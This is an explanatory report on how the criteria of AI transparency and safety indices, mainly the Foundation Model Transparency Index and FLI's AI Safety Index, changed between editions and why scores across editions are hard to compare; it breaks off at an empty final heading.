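# Changing criteria in AI safety and transparency indices, and whether scores can be compared across editions

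## What do these indices score, and what can change between editions?

An AI safety or transparency index publicly rates companies that develop large AI systems on what they disclose about their models, how they manage the risks, or both. Such indices are common outside AI. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) cites the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries, and Ranking Digital Rights' Corporate Accountability Index, which ranks companies. Indices for AI developers are recent. A team led from Stanford University published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) in October 2023. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index at the end of that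 year.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 9 of the 100 criteria carried over unchanged from 2024. The fall could therefore mean that companies disclosed less, that the criteria became harder to meet, or both. Readers still tend to treat successive scores as a trend. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, foundation model transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the new criteria when it announced the results, but wrote in the next sentence that individual companies had become significantly less transparent, citing Meta's drop from 60 to 31.

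An edition is one published round of an index, with its own date, criteria, companies and scores. An indicator is a single item on which a company is scored, such as whether it discloses its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). The rubric is the full set of indicators plus the rules for awarding points or grades.

### The three indices

The FMTI covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other products run. Its team, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores each company out of 100, with one point for each yes-or-no indicator of transparency. The indicators follow a model's supply chain, from the data, labor and computing power used to build it, through the model's own properties, to its distribution and use. Two team members score every item separately and discuss their disagreements. Each company then sees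 its draft result and can contest it. All ten companies responded in 2023, and eight contested some of their scores. Wan and colleagues report that these exchanges raised scores by an average of 9.71 points in 2025.

FLI's AI Safety Index relies on the judgment of independent experts. FLI's staff gather evidence on each company from public documents and an optional company survey, and organize it by indicator. The experts review this evidence and give each company a letter grade in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each letter corresponds to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the domain scores and converts the result to an overall letter grade. The published grades appear to be rounded down. In Future of Life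 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. The indicators have no points or fixed weights, so reviewers can weigh them as they see fit, and FLI keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders can therefore identify which indicators changed between two editions, but they cannot calculate how much those changes affected the scores.

Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch alone, without funding or institutional backing. Stein-Perlman listed actions that frontier AI companies should take to avert extreme harm, weighted each one, and judged how far each company did them. The site showed each company's results as percentages, both overall and for categories such as deployment, risk assessment, security and internal governance. According to Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. The institute also used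 the site's tracking of safety research as evidence for the AI Safety Index, so the two scorecards are not wholly independent.

Of the three, only the FMTI is designed to measure disclosure alone. For example, a company earns the carbon footprint point by publishing its footprint, however large it is. A few items also depend on what the company does, since a developer can hardly disclose a public bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who find flaws) without running one, but most depend only on disclosure.

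The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch score both disclosure and conduct. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) look at what companies publish, how their models perform on safety tests, and what happened after serious incidents. FLI acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, the winter edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with improved governance and accountability mechanisms because the company shared details of its whistleblower policy. FLI learned more about the policy, but the policy itself may not have improved.

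The same act can raise a developer's score on one index and lower it on another, so a higher score on one index is no evidence of how the developer would score on the others. When a developer releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone to run it, the FMTI team awards a point. Under AI Lab Watch's 2024 deployment criteria, the developer could lose credit for that release, because Stein-Perlman wanted companies to keep their most powerful models private or behind an interface, or at least to name a risk finding that would make them stop releasing weights.

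### Editions so far

| Index | Edition | Published | Companies | Indicators | Scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI | 2023 | October 2023 | 10 | 100 | Index team |
| FMTI | 2024 | May 2024 | 14 | 100, all from 2023 | Index team |
| FMTI | 2025 | December 2025 | 13 | 100, of which 9 unchanged | Index team |
| AI Safety Index | 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | – | 7 experts |
| AI Safety Index | Summer 2025 | July 2025 | 7 | 33 or 34 | 6 experts |
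| AI Safety Index | Winter 2025 | December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 experts |
| AI Safety Index | Summer 2026 | July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 experts |

Some of these entries rest on inconsistent or incomplete sources. For Summer 2025, the two-page summary of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives 34 indicators, but the domain counts on that edition's web page add up to 33. Future of Life Institute's list of past editions gives the companies and reviewers for the first edition, but not the number of indicators. It dates that edition to November 2024, although the press coverage on the page of *AI Safety Index* (2024) starts on 12 December. AI Lab Watch has no row because Stein-Perlman revised a live website and did not issue numbered rounds. Its 2024 and 2025 versions can still be compared as if they were editions.

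The indicator column is a poor guide to how much an index changed between editions. The FMTI has had 100 indicators in every edition, but nearly all of them changed between the second and third. The AI Safety Index has had a different total in each edition since Summer 2025, but Future of Life Institute kept all 35 of the Winter 2025 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition and added two.

### What can move a score

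Seven things can change a company's score between editions: its practice, the indicators, the strictness of scoring, the reporting method, the set of companies, the flagship model and the graders. Most readers want to know about the company's practice, and the other six make changes in it harder to identify.

Developers' disclosure practices can change between editions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but Wan and colleagues note that it had stopped by 2025.

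New indicators can also change a company's score when its behavior has not changed. One of the two indicators FLI added in July 2026 concerns military use of AI. A company that supplied armed forces throughout 2025 and 2026 was not scored on this in the December 2025 edition but was in the July 2026 edition.

A criterion can become stricter even when its topic stays the same. The old FMTI rubric gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", but Wan and colleagues came to think that this rewarded uninformative statements, such as that a language model can do "text generation". Since 2025, developers have had to list the capabilities they specifically optimized for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A company could therefore have lost the point without changing its documentation.

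The reporting method is the way scorers get their evidence, either by searching for it themselves or by receiving it from the company. Anthropic sent the FMTI team a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the team had to search for the evidence itself. For the six companies that sent no report in 2025, the team also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on 8. Not everything the agent found was worth a point, but a team relying on its own search would have had less evidence. A company that writes its own report is less likely to have evidence overlooked, and it can also use the report to disclose facts that were not public before.

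Adding or removing companies changes an index's average but not any company's own score. Mistral joined the AI Safety Index in July 2026 and came last with 0.33. The mean of all nine overall scores in that edition is 1.27, or 1.39 without Mistral. The usual remedy is to compare averages only over the matched panel, meaning the companies scored in both editions. For the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index, that panel has eight companies. For the FMTI's 2024 and 2025 editions it has nine, because four of the thirteen companies in 2025 were new.

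The flagship model, the one model for which a company is scored in a given edition, can also change. AI21 Labs entered the 2023 FMTI with Jurassic-2, a closed model, and the 2025 edition with Jamba-1.6, whose weights anyone can download. The switch earns the company a point for open weights whether or not its general attitude to disclosure has changed. This is a borderline case, since releasing an open model was also the company's choice. The score is misleading when readers take it as a judgment of everything the company makes.

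Graders also disagree, even on yes-or-no items. In 2025 the two FMTI scorers initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgments (about 11%), and that was the best agreement rate of any edition. Letter grades for whole domains leave far more room for judgment, so the makeup of the panel matters more. Between the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index and the next edition, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left the panel, Robert Trager of Oxford joined, and six reviewers stayed. If the two who left graded more harshly or more leniently than Trager, grades would have changed for that reason alone.

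### Open and hidden drift

Rubric drift is a change in the rubric, or in how it is applied, that can change a company's score even when its conduct stays the same. New indicators, stricter scoring and a different panel all count. Changing which companies are scored does not, because it doesn't affect any company's score. A change in the reporting method counts in some cases. If scorers only find more of what was already public, the higher score comes from the search, not from a change in conduct, but if a company publishes something new to fill in its report, its conduct has changed.

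Drift is open when a reader can see it by comparing the indicator lists of two editions and finding that an item was added, removed or reworded. FLI's military indicator and the FMTI's rewritten capability indicator are both examples. Open drift can be large and still do limited damage to comparisons between editions, because readers know to allow for it.

Hidden drift occurs when an indicator keeps its name but its benchmark (a standard test for models), evidence or threshold for a good mark changes. For example, the AI Safety Index has an indicator called "Center for AI Safety Benchmarks", which is named after the publisher of the tests, not a specific test. The Center could replace every test, and the indicator would look the same in the next edition.

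Recent changes by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) affect the evidence reviewers see and may affect the thresholds they apply. In its 2026 survey, FLI began asking companies to describe their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator of their models. The indicators on external testing kept their names, but reviewers could now have facts about independence that earlier panels may have lacked. FLI also set the evidence beside recent state laws from California, New York and Illinois, where the previous edition had used only the European Union's code of practice for this purpose. It told reviewers that the laws were context and did not set grading thresholds, but a reviewer who learns that a practice will soon be a legal minimum may well give less credit for it. FLI describes both changes in its methodology, but a reader who compares only the scorecards would miss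 them. The published results give no grades below the domain level, so readers cannot tell from them whether either change affected any grade.

The three main ways to separate drift from conduct are anchor indicators, rescoring and linking. An anchor indicator keeps the same wording and scoring rule in two editions, so it can connect them; the FMTI's nine unchanged items could serve as anchors. Rescoring applies one edition's rubric to another edition's evidence, for instance by marking the reports that companies submitted in 2024 against the 2025 indicators. It takes more work than comparing anchors, but it covers the whole rubric, and it can also expose hidden drift if the same people mark both sets of evidence. Linking uses a calculation to place scores from two different rubrics on one scale. It requires either indicators that both rubrics share or companies whose evidence someone has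 scored under both.

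## Why did transparency scores rise in 2024 when the indicators stayed the same?

About two-thirds of the rise in FMTI scores in 2024 came from facts that companies first made public while taking part in the index. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, which *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) presents as a real improvement in transparency. The FMTI team kept the wording of all 100 indicators from 2023 and the threshold for earning each point, so any of them could serve as an anchor indicator, but it changed how it gathered evidence.

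### From searching to asking

In 2023 the team searched for the evidence itself, following a fixed protocol for each indicator and counting only what developers had published by September 15. Companies then had two weeks to contest their draft scores. They could correct the team's reading of their documents, but they could not raise their scores by publishing something new, because the same cutoff applied. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the eight companies that objected each contested 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points on average.

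For the 2024 edition, the team asked 19 companies to report on each of the 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. Stanford CRFM (2024), the university center that runs the index, called this "the big change in our process". The team hoped to miss less evidence, spend less time searching and guess less often about whether a vague passage satisfied an indicator. It also wanted to give companies a chance to disclose more. The companies submitted their reports in February, two researchers scored them in March, and the companies responded in April by email and video call. Companies could add new facts in their reports or their responses. The team then published the final reports, including any new facts.

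Companies also disclose things in a questionnaire that they would rarely put on a website. The FMTI's scorers gave points for some negative statements, even for a statement that a company does not share a certain kind of information. OpenAI gained one point in 2024 for explaining that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. This implied that OpenAI could not detect GPT-4's output. Microsoft and Mistral each received all seven points for data labor, the work of people who write or label training data, after reporting that they used no such labor from outside their own organizations.

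The new method could also lower a score. In 2023 the team sometimes gave a company credit for documents that the company did not think satisfied an indicator. In 2024 the team relied on the company's report and gave no point if the report did not include the information. Meta, for example, lost the point for disclosing how long it took to develop Llama 2, although it had earned that point in 2023 for the same model. The indicator's wording had not changed, and what Meta had published probably had not either, since published facts about a finished model seldom disappear. Either Meta left the development time out of its report or the scorers judged the disclosure differently.

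The two researchers agreed on 85.2% of their initial judgments in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024, so the reports did not make the indicators noticeably easier to score. These agreement rates would not show whether both researchers had become more lenient or stricter together.

The team also let companies choose their own flagship models in 2024, after choosing for them in 2023. It told companies to weigh the resources spent on each model, its capabilities and its impact on society. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check these choices, and that a company might have picked its most transparent model to get a higher score.

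### The companies scored in both editions

The matched panel has eight companies, and all of them improved.

| Company | 2023 model | 2024 model | 2023 score | 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | StarCoder | 53 | 85 | +32 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Titan Text Express | 12 | 41 | +29 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 | 36 | 51 | +15 |
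| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Video Diffusion | 47 | 58 | +11 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Mean | | | 39.4 | 58.3 | +18.9 |

Cohere and Inflection, which scored 34 and 21 in 2023, declined to take part in 2024. Removing them raises the 2023 average from 37 to 39.4. Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer joined in 2024 and averaged 57.5, slightly below the returning companies. The change of companies therefore accounts for only about 2 points of the 21-point rise in the published average.

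However, three of the eight companies, AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon, contributed 111 of the 151 points gained, which put the mean rise of 18.9 points above the median of 13. Hugging Face's two scores are also only loosely comparable, because they cover models from different research collaborations. The 2023 score was for a model from BigScience, which Hugging Face led, and the 2024 score was for a model that Hugging Face built with ServiceNow through BigCode.

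New flagship models do not seem to explain the overall rise. The three companies with the same model in both editions gained 19.0 points on average, and the five with a new model gained 18.8. This is weak evidence, because AI21 Labs alone accounted for 50 of the 57 points gained by the three companies that kept the same model.

One company's switch to a new model could greatly change the average score on a single topic. The average for data access, which covers whether outsiders can inspect the training data, fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the fall to the legal risks of revealing data. But the 20% came from two of the ten companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, and the 7% came from one of the fourteen entries, Hugging Face and its partners. Stability AI lost its points when it moved from an image model to a video model. Legal risk may have kept it from giving access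 to the newer model's data, but the scores do not show that any company closed off data it had previously shared.

### What the companies disclosed

The companies gave new information on 16.6 indicators each on average, or 233 items in total. An item counted as new if it was not public when the 2024 process began. Some items did not meet the threshold for a point, so the new information raised the average score by 14.2 points, not 16.6. On 26 of the 100 indicators, Bommasani and colleagues found new information from four or more companies.

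Data labor had the most new items, with 28. Computing power and usage policies had 24 each, training data had 18, and the models' impact on society had 17. The companies added only four items on basic model properties and two on access to the model.

The clearest gains were in computing power, where the average score rose from 17% to 51%. Six companies disclosed information that had not been public before about how much computation they had used, and four did the same for energy use. Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia processors for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI21 Labs put its emissions at 200 to 300 tonnes.

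The rise in the data labor score, from 17% to 50%, is less impressive. It depended heavily on three developers that used no outside labor, and without them the 2024 score is 36%. Of the developers that said they used outside labor, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid.

Training data remained largely secret. The average score for training data rose from 20% to 34%, but only Hugging Face and its partners earned points for disclosing who created the data, its copyright and license status, or the personal information in it. Asking companies for reports did little to change this, which suggests that they had stronger reasons to withhold these facts than to score well.

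### New facts, better searching or willing companies?

The average may have risen because companies published new information, because the team saw more of what was already public, or because the companies that took part were those most willing to disclose.

New information accounts for the largest share of the rise. Without the 14.2 points it added, the 2024 average would have been 43.7. New information can't always be clearly separated from better searching, though, because some of it only clarified documents that were already public. Amazon, for instance, explained how its policy on what users may do with its model fits with its policy on how the model should behave.

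Better searching probably accounts for much less of the rise. The 43.7 points for information that was already public are about 4 more than the matched panel's 2023 average of 39.4. That difference covers evidence that the 2023 search missed, facts that companies published between the two editions, and new models. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers 14 companies and the second only eight. The 2023 rebuttals also suggest that the search missed little, because companies that checked the team's work gained just 1.25 points on average.

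AI21 Labs may be an exception. It was one of two companies that did not contest any scores in 2023, so it had not corrected the team's evidence. In 2024, new information accounted for roughly half of its 75 points. The remaining points, in the high thirties, are still about a dozen more than it received in 2023 for the same model. The team may have missed some of the information behind those extra points in 2023, or AI21 may have published it after the September cutoff.

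A company that only gathers its old disclosures into one report tells the public nothing new, though some readers may see making them easier to find as a gain in its own right. A single report is easier to use than scattered web pages, and Bommasani and colleagues ask whether information is truly transparent if a systematic and laborious search fails to find it.

Selection had a modest effect on the average. If Cohere and Inflection had taken part in 2024 and repeated their old scores, the original ten companies would have averaged 52.1, a rise of 15 points instead of 21. The team also sent its request to Databricks, xAI and the Chinese developer 01.AI, but they do not appear in the results. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had agreed to answer 100 questions about their transparency, so their average is an unreliable guide to companies that would not.

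### Would companies have published without the index?

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the disclosures were real and that the index probably helped bring them about. Every company that took part disclosed something new, and the topics with large gains tended to be those with the most new information. Outside the index, AI21 Labs released its first model card (a standard document describing a model) for Jurassic-2 during the process, and Aleph Alpha and Stability AI significantly changed theirs. Some developers told the team they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were, so customers could have pushed for some of these disclosures even without an index.

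Companies disclosed other facts only because the team asked. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company's published report, says that AI21 trained Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It gives the source as "Disclosed as part of FMTI v1.1", the 2024 edition. The team had scored the same model in 2023 and given AI21 no point for this item. AI21 earned the point in 2024 under the rules because the figure is now public. But the 2024 score included information that AI21 published at the team's request, whereas the 2023 score covered only what it had published unprompted.

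The newcomers' scores help separate the effect of asking companies for information from the effect of having been scored before. Bommasani and colleagues took this comparison from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's audit of face recognition systems. Three systems that researchers had publicly criticized a year earlier had greatly reduced their gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, but two systems new to the audit had gaps like those the first three had started with. In 2024, the returning companies scored less than a point above the newcomers. Their lead should have been much larger if publicity from the 2023 FMTI had driven the gains.

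That result fits better with the idea that the request for reports raised everyone's score, but it is not conclusive. Three of the six newcomers had released their models' weights, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and developers that release weights tend to score somewhat higher. The newcomers could also read the 2023 indicators and results before writing their reports. To test the effect of the request more directly, the team could have repeated its 2023 search on all 14 companies before opening their reports.

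The 14.2 points are probably an upper limit on the effect of asking companies for information. If a company had already planned to publish a model card in the spring of 2024, the card's contents would have counted as new information even if the index played no part in the decision. The rest of the gain would last only where companies made the same disclosures for their next models. AI21 Labs, which had gained more than any other returning company, did not keep up its disclosures on computing power.

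## How did the Foundation Model Transparency Index rewrite its indicators in 2025?

The FMTI team changed its indicators for the first time in the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues kept 9 of the original 100, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. They made the derived indicators by rewriting an old definition or its scoring notes, splitting one indicator into several, or merging several into one.

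The team drafted the new indicators between January and March 2025. Its advisory board and some outside AI researchers then reviewed the draft, and the team began contacting companies in late April. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a satisfactory answer. Companies had not received such examples in earlier editions.

### Where the 100 points went

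The team kept the three domains of the old rubric: upstream (the resources used to build a model), model (its properties, capabilities and risks) and downstream (its distribution and use). Upstream went from 32 indicators to 34, model from 33 to 30, and downstream from 35 to 36.

These totals understate the change because the team also moved six old indicators, three on model updates and three on distribution, from the downstream domain to the model domain. With those six reclassified, the old rubric would have had 39 model indicators and 29 downstream ones, so the model domain lost nine indicators and the downstream domain gained seven. This matters when comparing domain scores. Wan and colleagues report that Meta lost 13 points on model and 8 on downstream between 2024 and 2025, and add only that the number of indicators per domain changed slightly.

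The team reorganized the domains' 23 subdomains into 19. The table groups old and new subdomains by topic, with the number of indicators in brackets. A few indicators also moved between rows, such as the one on detecting machine-generated content, which went from distribution to downstream mitigations.

| Topic | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and data labor | Data (10), data labor (7), data access (2), data mitigations (2) | Data acquisition (12), data processing (3), data properties (5) |
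| Computing power | Compute (7) | Compute (9) |
| Training methods and cost | Methods (4) | Methods (3), other resources (2) |
| Basic facts about the model | Model basics (6), inference (2) | Model information (4) |
| Access to the model | Model access (3) | Model access (4) |
| Capabilities | Capabilities (5) | Capabilities (4) |
| Risks | Risks (7), limitations (3), trustworthiness (2) | Risks (5) |
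| Safeguards in the model | Model mitigations (5) | Model mitigations (5) |
| Release and updates | Distribution (7), model updates (3) | Release (8) |
| Rules for users | Usage policy (5) | Acceptable use policy (5) |
| Rules for the model's behavior | Model behavior policy (3) | Model behavior policy (4) |
| Use and impact | Impact (7), user data protection (3) | Impact (7), usage data (5) |
| Feedback and monitoring | Feedback (3) | Post-deployment monitoring (7) |
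| Help for downstream developers | Downstream documentation (2) | Downstream mitigations (5) |
| User interface | User interface (2) | – |
| Internal accountability | – | Accountability (3) |

A topic's weight in the total score is the number of indicators on it, and risk lost the most weight in 2025. The number of indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness fell from twelve to five, and Wan and colleagues describe two of those five, on evaluation by outside parties, as additions. A company that publishes thorough risk assessments and little else could therefore earn fewer points in 2025 than in 2024.

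Training data kept almost the same weight in the index, with 20 indicators instead of 21, but the indicators themselves changed. Companies no longer earn separate points for disclosing the copyright status of their training data or the personal information in it. In 2024 only Hugging Face and its partners had earned those points, so dropping them did not lower the other companies' scores and made room for indicators they might earn. On the index's website, Bommasani and colleagues write that companies disclosed little about copyright, licenses and personal information in the first two editions, and that this "continues to be the case in 2025". The low 2025 scores they cite are for other questions about data, such as where it came from and which languages it contains.

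The impact subdomain has seven indicators in both rubrics, but the team kept only one of them, which covers the developer's own products and services. Companies used to earn points for direct statements about impact, such as which market sectors their model affected. Now they earn points for facts about who uses the model, including the five largest enterprise customers and the five largest government contracts. The team also replaced the old usage policy indicators on justifying enforcement and hearing appeals with ones that require statistics on how often companies enforce their policies and an explanation of how those policies differ between regions.

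### What merging and splitting do to a score

Merging indicators removed partial credit. Under the old rubric, a developer could earn one point each for disclosing its model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. In 2025 these became a single indicator, "basic model properties", which awards its point only if the developer discloses all five. A company that disclosed only the input and output types would have dropped from two points to none, even if its documentation stayed the same. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points in the model information subdomain in 2025, and Wan and colleagues note that developers' documentation may give the input and output types but leave the rest of the model opaque.

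When the index merges five indicators into one, even a company that discloses everything they cover goes from five points to one. Whether its total score falls depends on how it does on the four new indicators that replace the ones removed.

The 2025 index has three indicators on data labor, down from seven. They cover the sources of new human-made data, the instructions given to the people who make it, and their working conditions. To earn the point for working conditions, a developer must state what the workers earn, name any country where at least a quarter of them live, and describe their protections. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scored report on Claude 4, the scorers found significant information on labor protections, including wellbeing standards for contractors, but gave no point because they found nothing on pay. The old rubric had a separate indicator for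 labor protections, and the same documents might have earned that point.

The merger also limits how many points a company can gain by having no data workers to report on. Microsoft and Mistral each earned seven points in 2024 for stating that they had none, but the same statement could have earned at most three in 2025.

The team replaced its old indicator on data sources with two new ones, covering the languages in the data and the subjects it covers. A company with a full breakdown could therefore gain a point. But the new indicators also require more precise information. For languages, a developer must list each one that makes up at least 1% of its text, give its share to two significant figures and explain how it identified the languages. A company that had described its sources in general terms could lose the old point and earn neither of the new ones.

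### Stricter rules for old topics

Wan and colleagues explain the revision through six design choices. Two of them, "raising the bar" and "codifying reproducibility", made points harder to earn.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the capabilities indicator as its main example of a stricter standard. Almost any description of a model's capabilities used to earn credit, but developers must now list the capabilities they optimized for in post-training. Seven of the 13 companies did so. Most of the others described what their models could do but did not make clear which abilities they had deliberately trained. The list also replaced two separate indicators, one for describing capabilities and one for demonstrating them, which reduced the number of points available. The index made similar changes for risks and for mitigations, the safeguards a developer builds into a model.

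The scoring notes can make an indicator stricter than its definition suggests. The indicator for data processing methods, which replaced several old indicators on curating and filtering data, requires a developer to disclose all of its methods. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". According to Stanford CRFM, the scorers gave no point, partly because "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. They also considered "cleaning" and "filtering" too broad. The example answer the team gave companies is a pipeline of six named steps, from removing web formatting to dividing the text into tokens.

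The 2025 rubric kept the indicator "external reproducibility of capabilities evaluation", on whether outsiders could repeat the developer's tests, but changed its standard. Under the 2023 scoring notes, results on standard benchmarks were assumed to be reproducible, a standard that Wan and colleagues concede was unclear. A developer must now publish the code and prompts it used. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations in 2025, but only AI21 Labs and IBM earned this point. A company that reported ordinary benchmark results in both years could therefore have earned the point in 2023 and lost it in 2025.

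The team applied the same idea to how models are built by adding an indicator for releasing code that lets others train and run the model. Only IBM met this indicator.

### Easier rules for what companies withhold

Companies had disclosed nothing on some topics in either of the first two editions. After talking with them, the team narrowed its requests on those topics to the largest items. For example, the old rubric covered every source of training data, but a developer now has to name only the five largest by volume, and the team was lenient about how companies ranked them.

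The index now makes more requests, each smaller than before. Developers must list their main sources separately for public datasets, data from their own users, licensed data, new human-made data and synthetic data (data generated by a model), and each list is worth one point. The lists must also be specific. Anthropic stated that it trained Claude 4 partly on data from Claude users who had opted in, but Stanford CRFM gave no point because it was unclear which products the statement covered.

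Some follow-up questions apply to each of the five sources, which makes them harder to satisfy. Anthropic, for example, had published instructions for data workers in earlier research, but the scorers could not tell whether it still used them for all of its main sources, so it earned no point for that question.

In a few cases, the limit of five broadened a requirement. For example, companies previously had to disclose what their usage policies allowed, and now they have to do so for their five main distribution channels. All 13 companies met the new requirement.

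The 2025 index also lets a company earn some points without publishing the information itself. The old indicators on energy use and carbon emissions required figures, which a developer that rents its computers may have to get from a cloud provider. Such a developer can now also earn the point by stating that it does not have the information and naming the company that does. The team generally gives the point when a contract forbids disclosure and the developer says so clearly. A company's own preference for secrecy is not enough. Anthropic called its payments for licensed data proprietary but did not earn the point, because it did not cite a specific contractual ban.

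This rule can produce odd results. Under the scoring notes, a developer earns a point on the indicator for data workers' conditions if it states that it is not aware of those conditions. Anthropic, which described its contractors' protections but not their pay, received no point.

Usage data is probably another case. Writer earned all five points in that subdomain and IBM earned four, even though Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Both companies sell mainly to other businesses, and both disclosed that they lacked key information about how those customers used their models. They presumably earned some of their points for saying so. Scorers had already accepted some negative statements in 2024, but the 2025 rubric made this a general policy. Readers now have to check a company's report as well as its score to learn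 whether a fact is public.

### New topics and a wider view of the company

The team added many of the 55 new indicators to modernize the rubric. Previously, the closest indicator to synthetic data covered data augmentation, meaning any steps a developer took to expand its data. Two new indicators now cover the sources and purpose of synthetic data specifically. The team also added indicators on agent protocols (shared conventions that let AI agents use tools or work with other agents), the intermediate text that reasoning models produce before answering, and developers' commitments to governments.

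An indicator on a new topic has no earlier version, so its difficulty can only be compared with that of whatever it replaced. The new indicators vary widely in difficulty. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed the agent protocols they supported, but none disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data contains the material used to test it. Such overlap can make test results look better than they should.

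The sixth design choice was to focus more on companies as organizations. The old rubric had an indicator on how a developer decided whether to release a model. The 2025 rubric covers the stages of a release and the level of risk at which the developer would hold a model back. It also has indicators on whether any internal or external body reviews the model before deployment, how the company organizes its AI staff, which models it plans next, and how it protects whistleblowers.

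These indicators also vary in difficulty. Nine companies published some kind of roadmap, but only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organizational chart. All three wrote their own reports for the index. Wan and colleagues cite the chart as an example of information that is unlikely to be public already, so a company that left the index's team to search for evidence had little chance of earning that point.

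Company-wide indicators make the score depend less on the choice of flagship model, because something like a whistleblower policy is the same whichever model a company enters. They also bring the FMTI a little closer to the AI Safety Index, which already covered governance.

### Which nine indicators stayed the same?

Wan and colleagues do not list the nine unchanged indicators in the text of their paper, but one of its figures maps the old rubric onto the new one. They also publish the full specification of every indicator in a GitHub repository. Comparing the definitions and scoring notes there, item by item, is the safest way to confirm which indicators can serve as anchors.

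The 2025 definitions suggest some likely members. Five closely match their 2023 versions:

- the stages of the model's development
- the learning objectives at each stage
- the change log
- statistics on use of the model by geography
- the model behaviors that the developer permits, restricts or prohibits

The other four probably come from a group that includes data size, computing hardware, development time, energy use, carbon emissions and detection of machine-generated content. Most of the compute indicators are less certain because the team renamed them. For example, "energy usage" became "energy usage for final training run". The one-line definition still refers to the energy used to build the model, which could include earlier experiments, so two companies might reasonably report different quantities.

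The paper's use of "retained" is not a reliable guide to the nine. Wan and colleagues apply the word to the indicator on a developer's own products and services, yet companies now have to list the top five, which they did not have to do before. Their examples of companies disclosing less on the same indicator have a similar problem. One concerns Amazon's protocol for numbering new versions of its models. Amazon may well have disclosed less in 2025, but the indicator had also been broadened to include deprecation, the retirement of old versions, which used to be a separate indicator.

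Even an indicator with identical wording and scoring notes may have become easier for some companies to meet. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 had an example answer for each indicator, and the team urged them to give complete answers instead of pointing to other documents. IBM followed the format of the examples in almost every answer. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers addressed the scoring criteria more directly than before. This helps readers, but part of any gain on such indicators could come from better instructions.

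### Why a chart of the three editions misleads

The team wrote a new set of 100 indicators, so scores are still out of 100 and look as if they measure the same thing as before. On the index's website, Bommasani and colleagues directly compare the 2025 average and individual companies' scores with those from both earlier editions. The headline of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the lower average as a decline in transparency itself.

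A line chart of the index's scores from 2023 to 2025 combines two different comparisons. The 2023 and 2024 scores are based on the same 100 indicators, though the team gathered its evidence differently. The 2024 and 2025 scores are based on lists that share nine indicators. The line doesn't show that the list changed, so the steep segment from 2024 to 2025 looks like a change in the companies alone.

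The nine shared indicators can account for at most nine points of any change. Meta's score fell by 29 and IBM's rose by 31, so at least 20 points of Meta's change and 22 of IBM's came from indicators that the team had rewritten, added or dropped. These changes may still be meaningful, because many of the rewritten indicators cover the same topics as before, and Meta, for example, may have disclosed less on them. But the difference between two total scores doesn't show how much of a change came from disclosure and how much from the new rubric.

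Wan and colleagues list the new indicators, companies, reporting methods and flagship models as possible reasons for the lower average score in 2025. To control for the change in companies, they compare those scored in both years. They do not rescore the 2024 reports under the new rubric, so the 2024 and 2025 scores on their charts are still based on different indicators.

### The next edition

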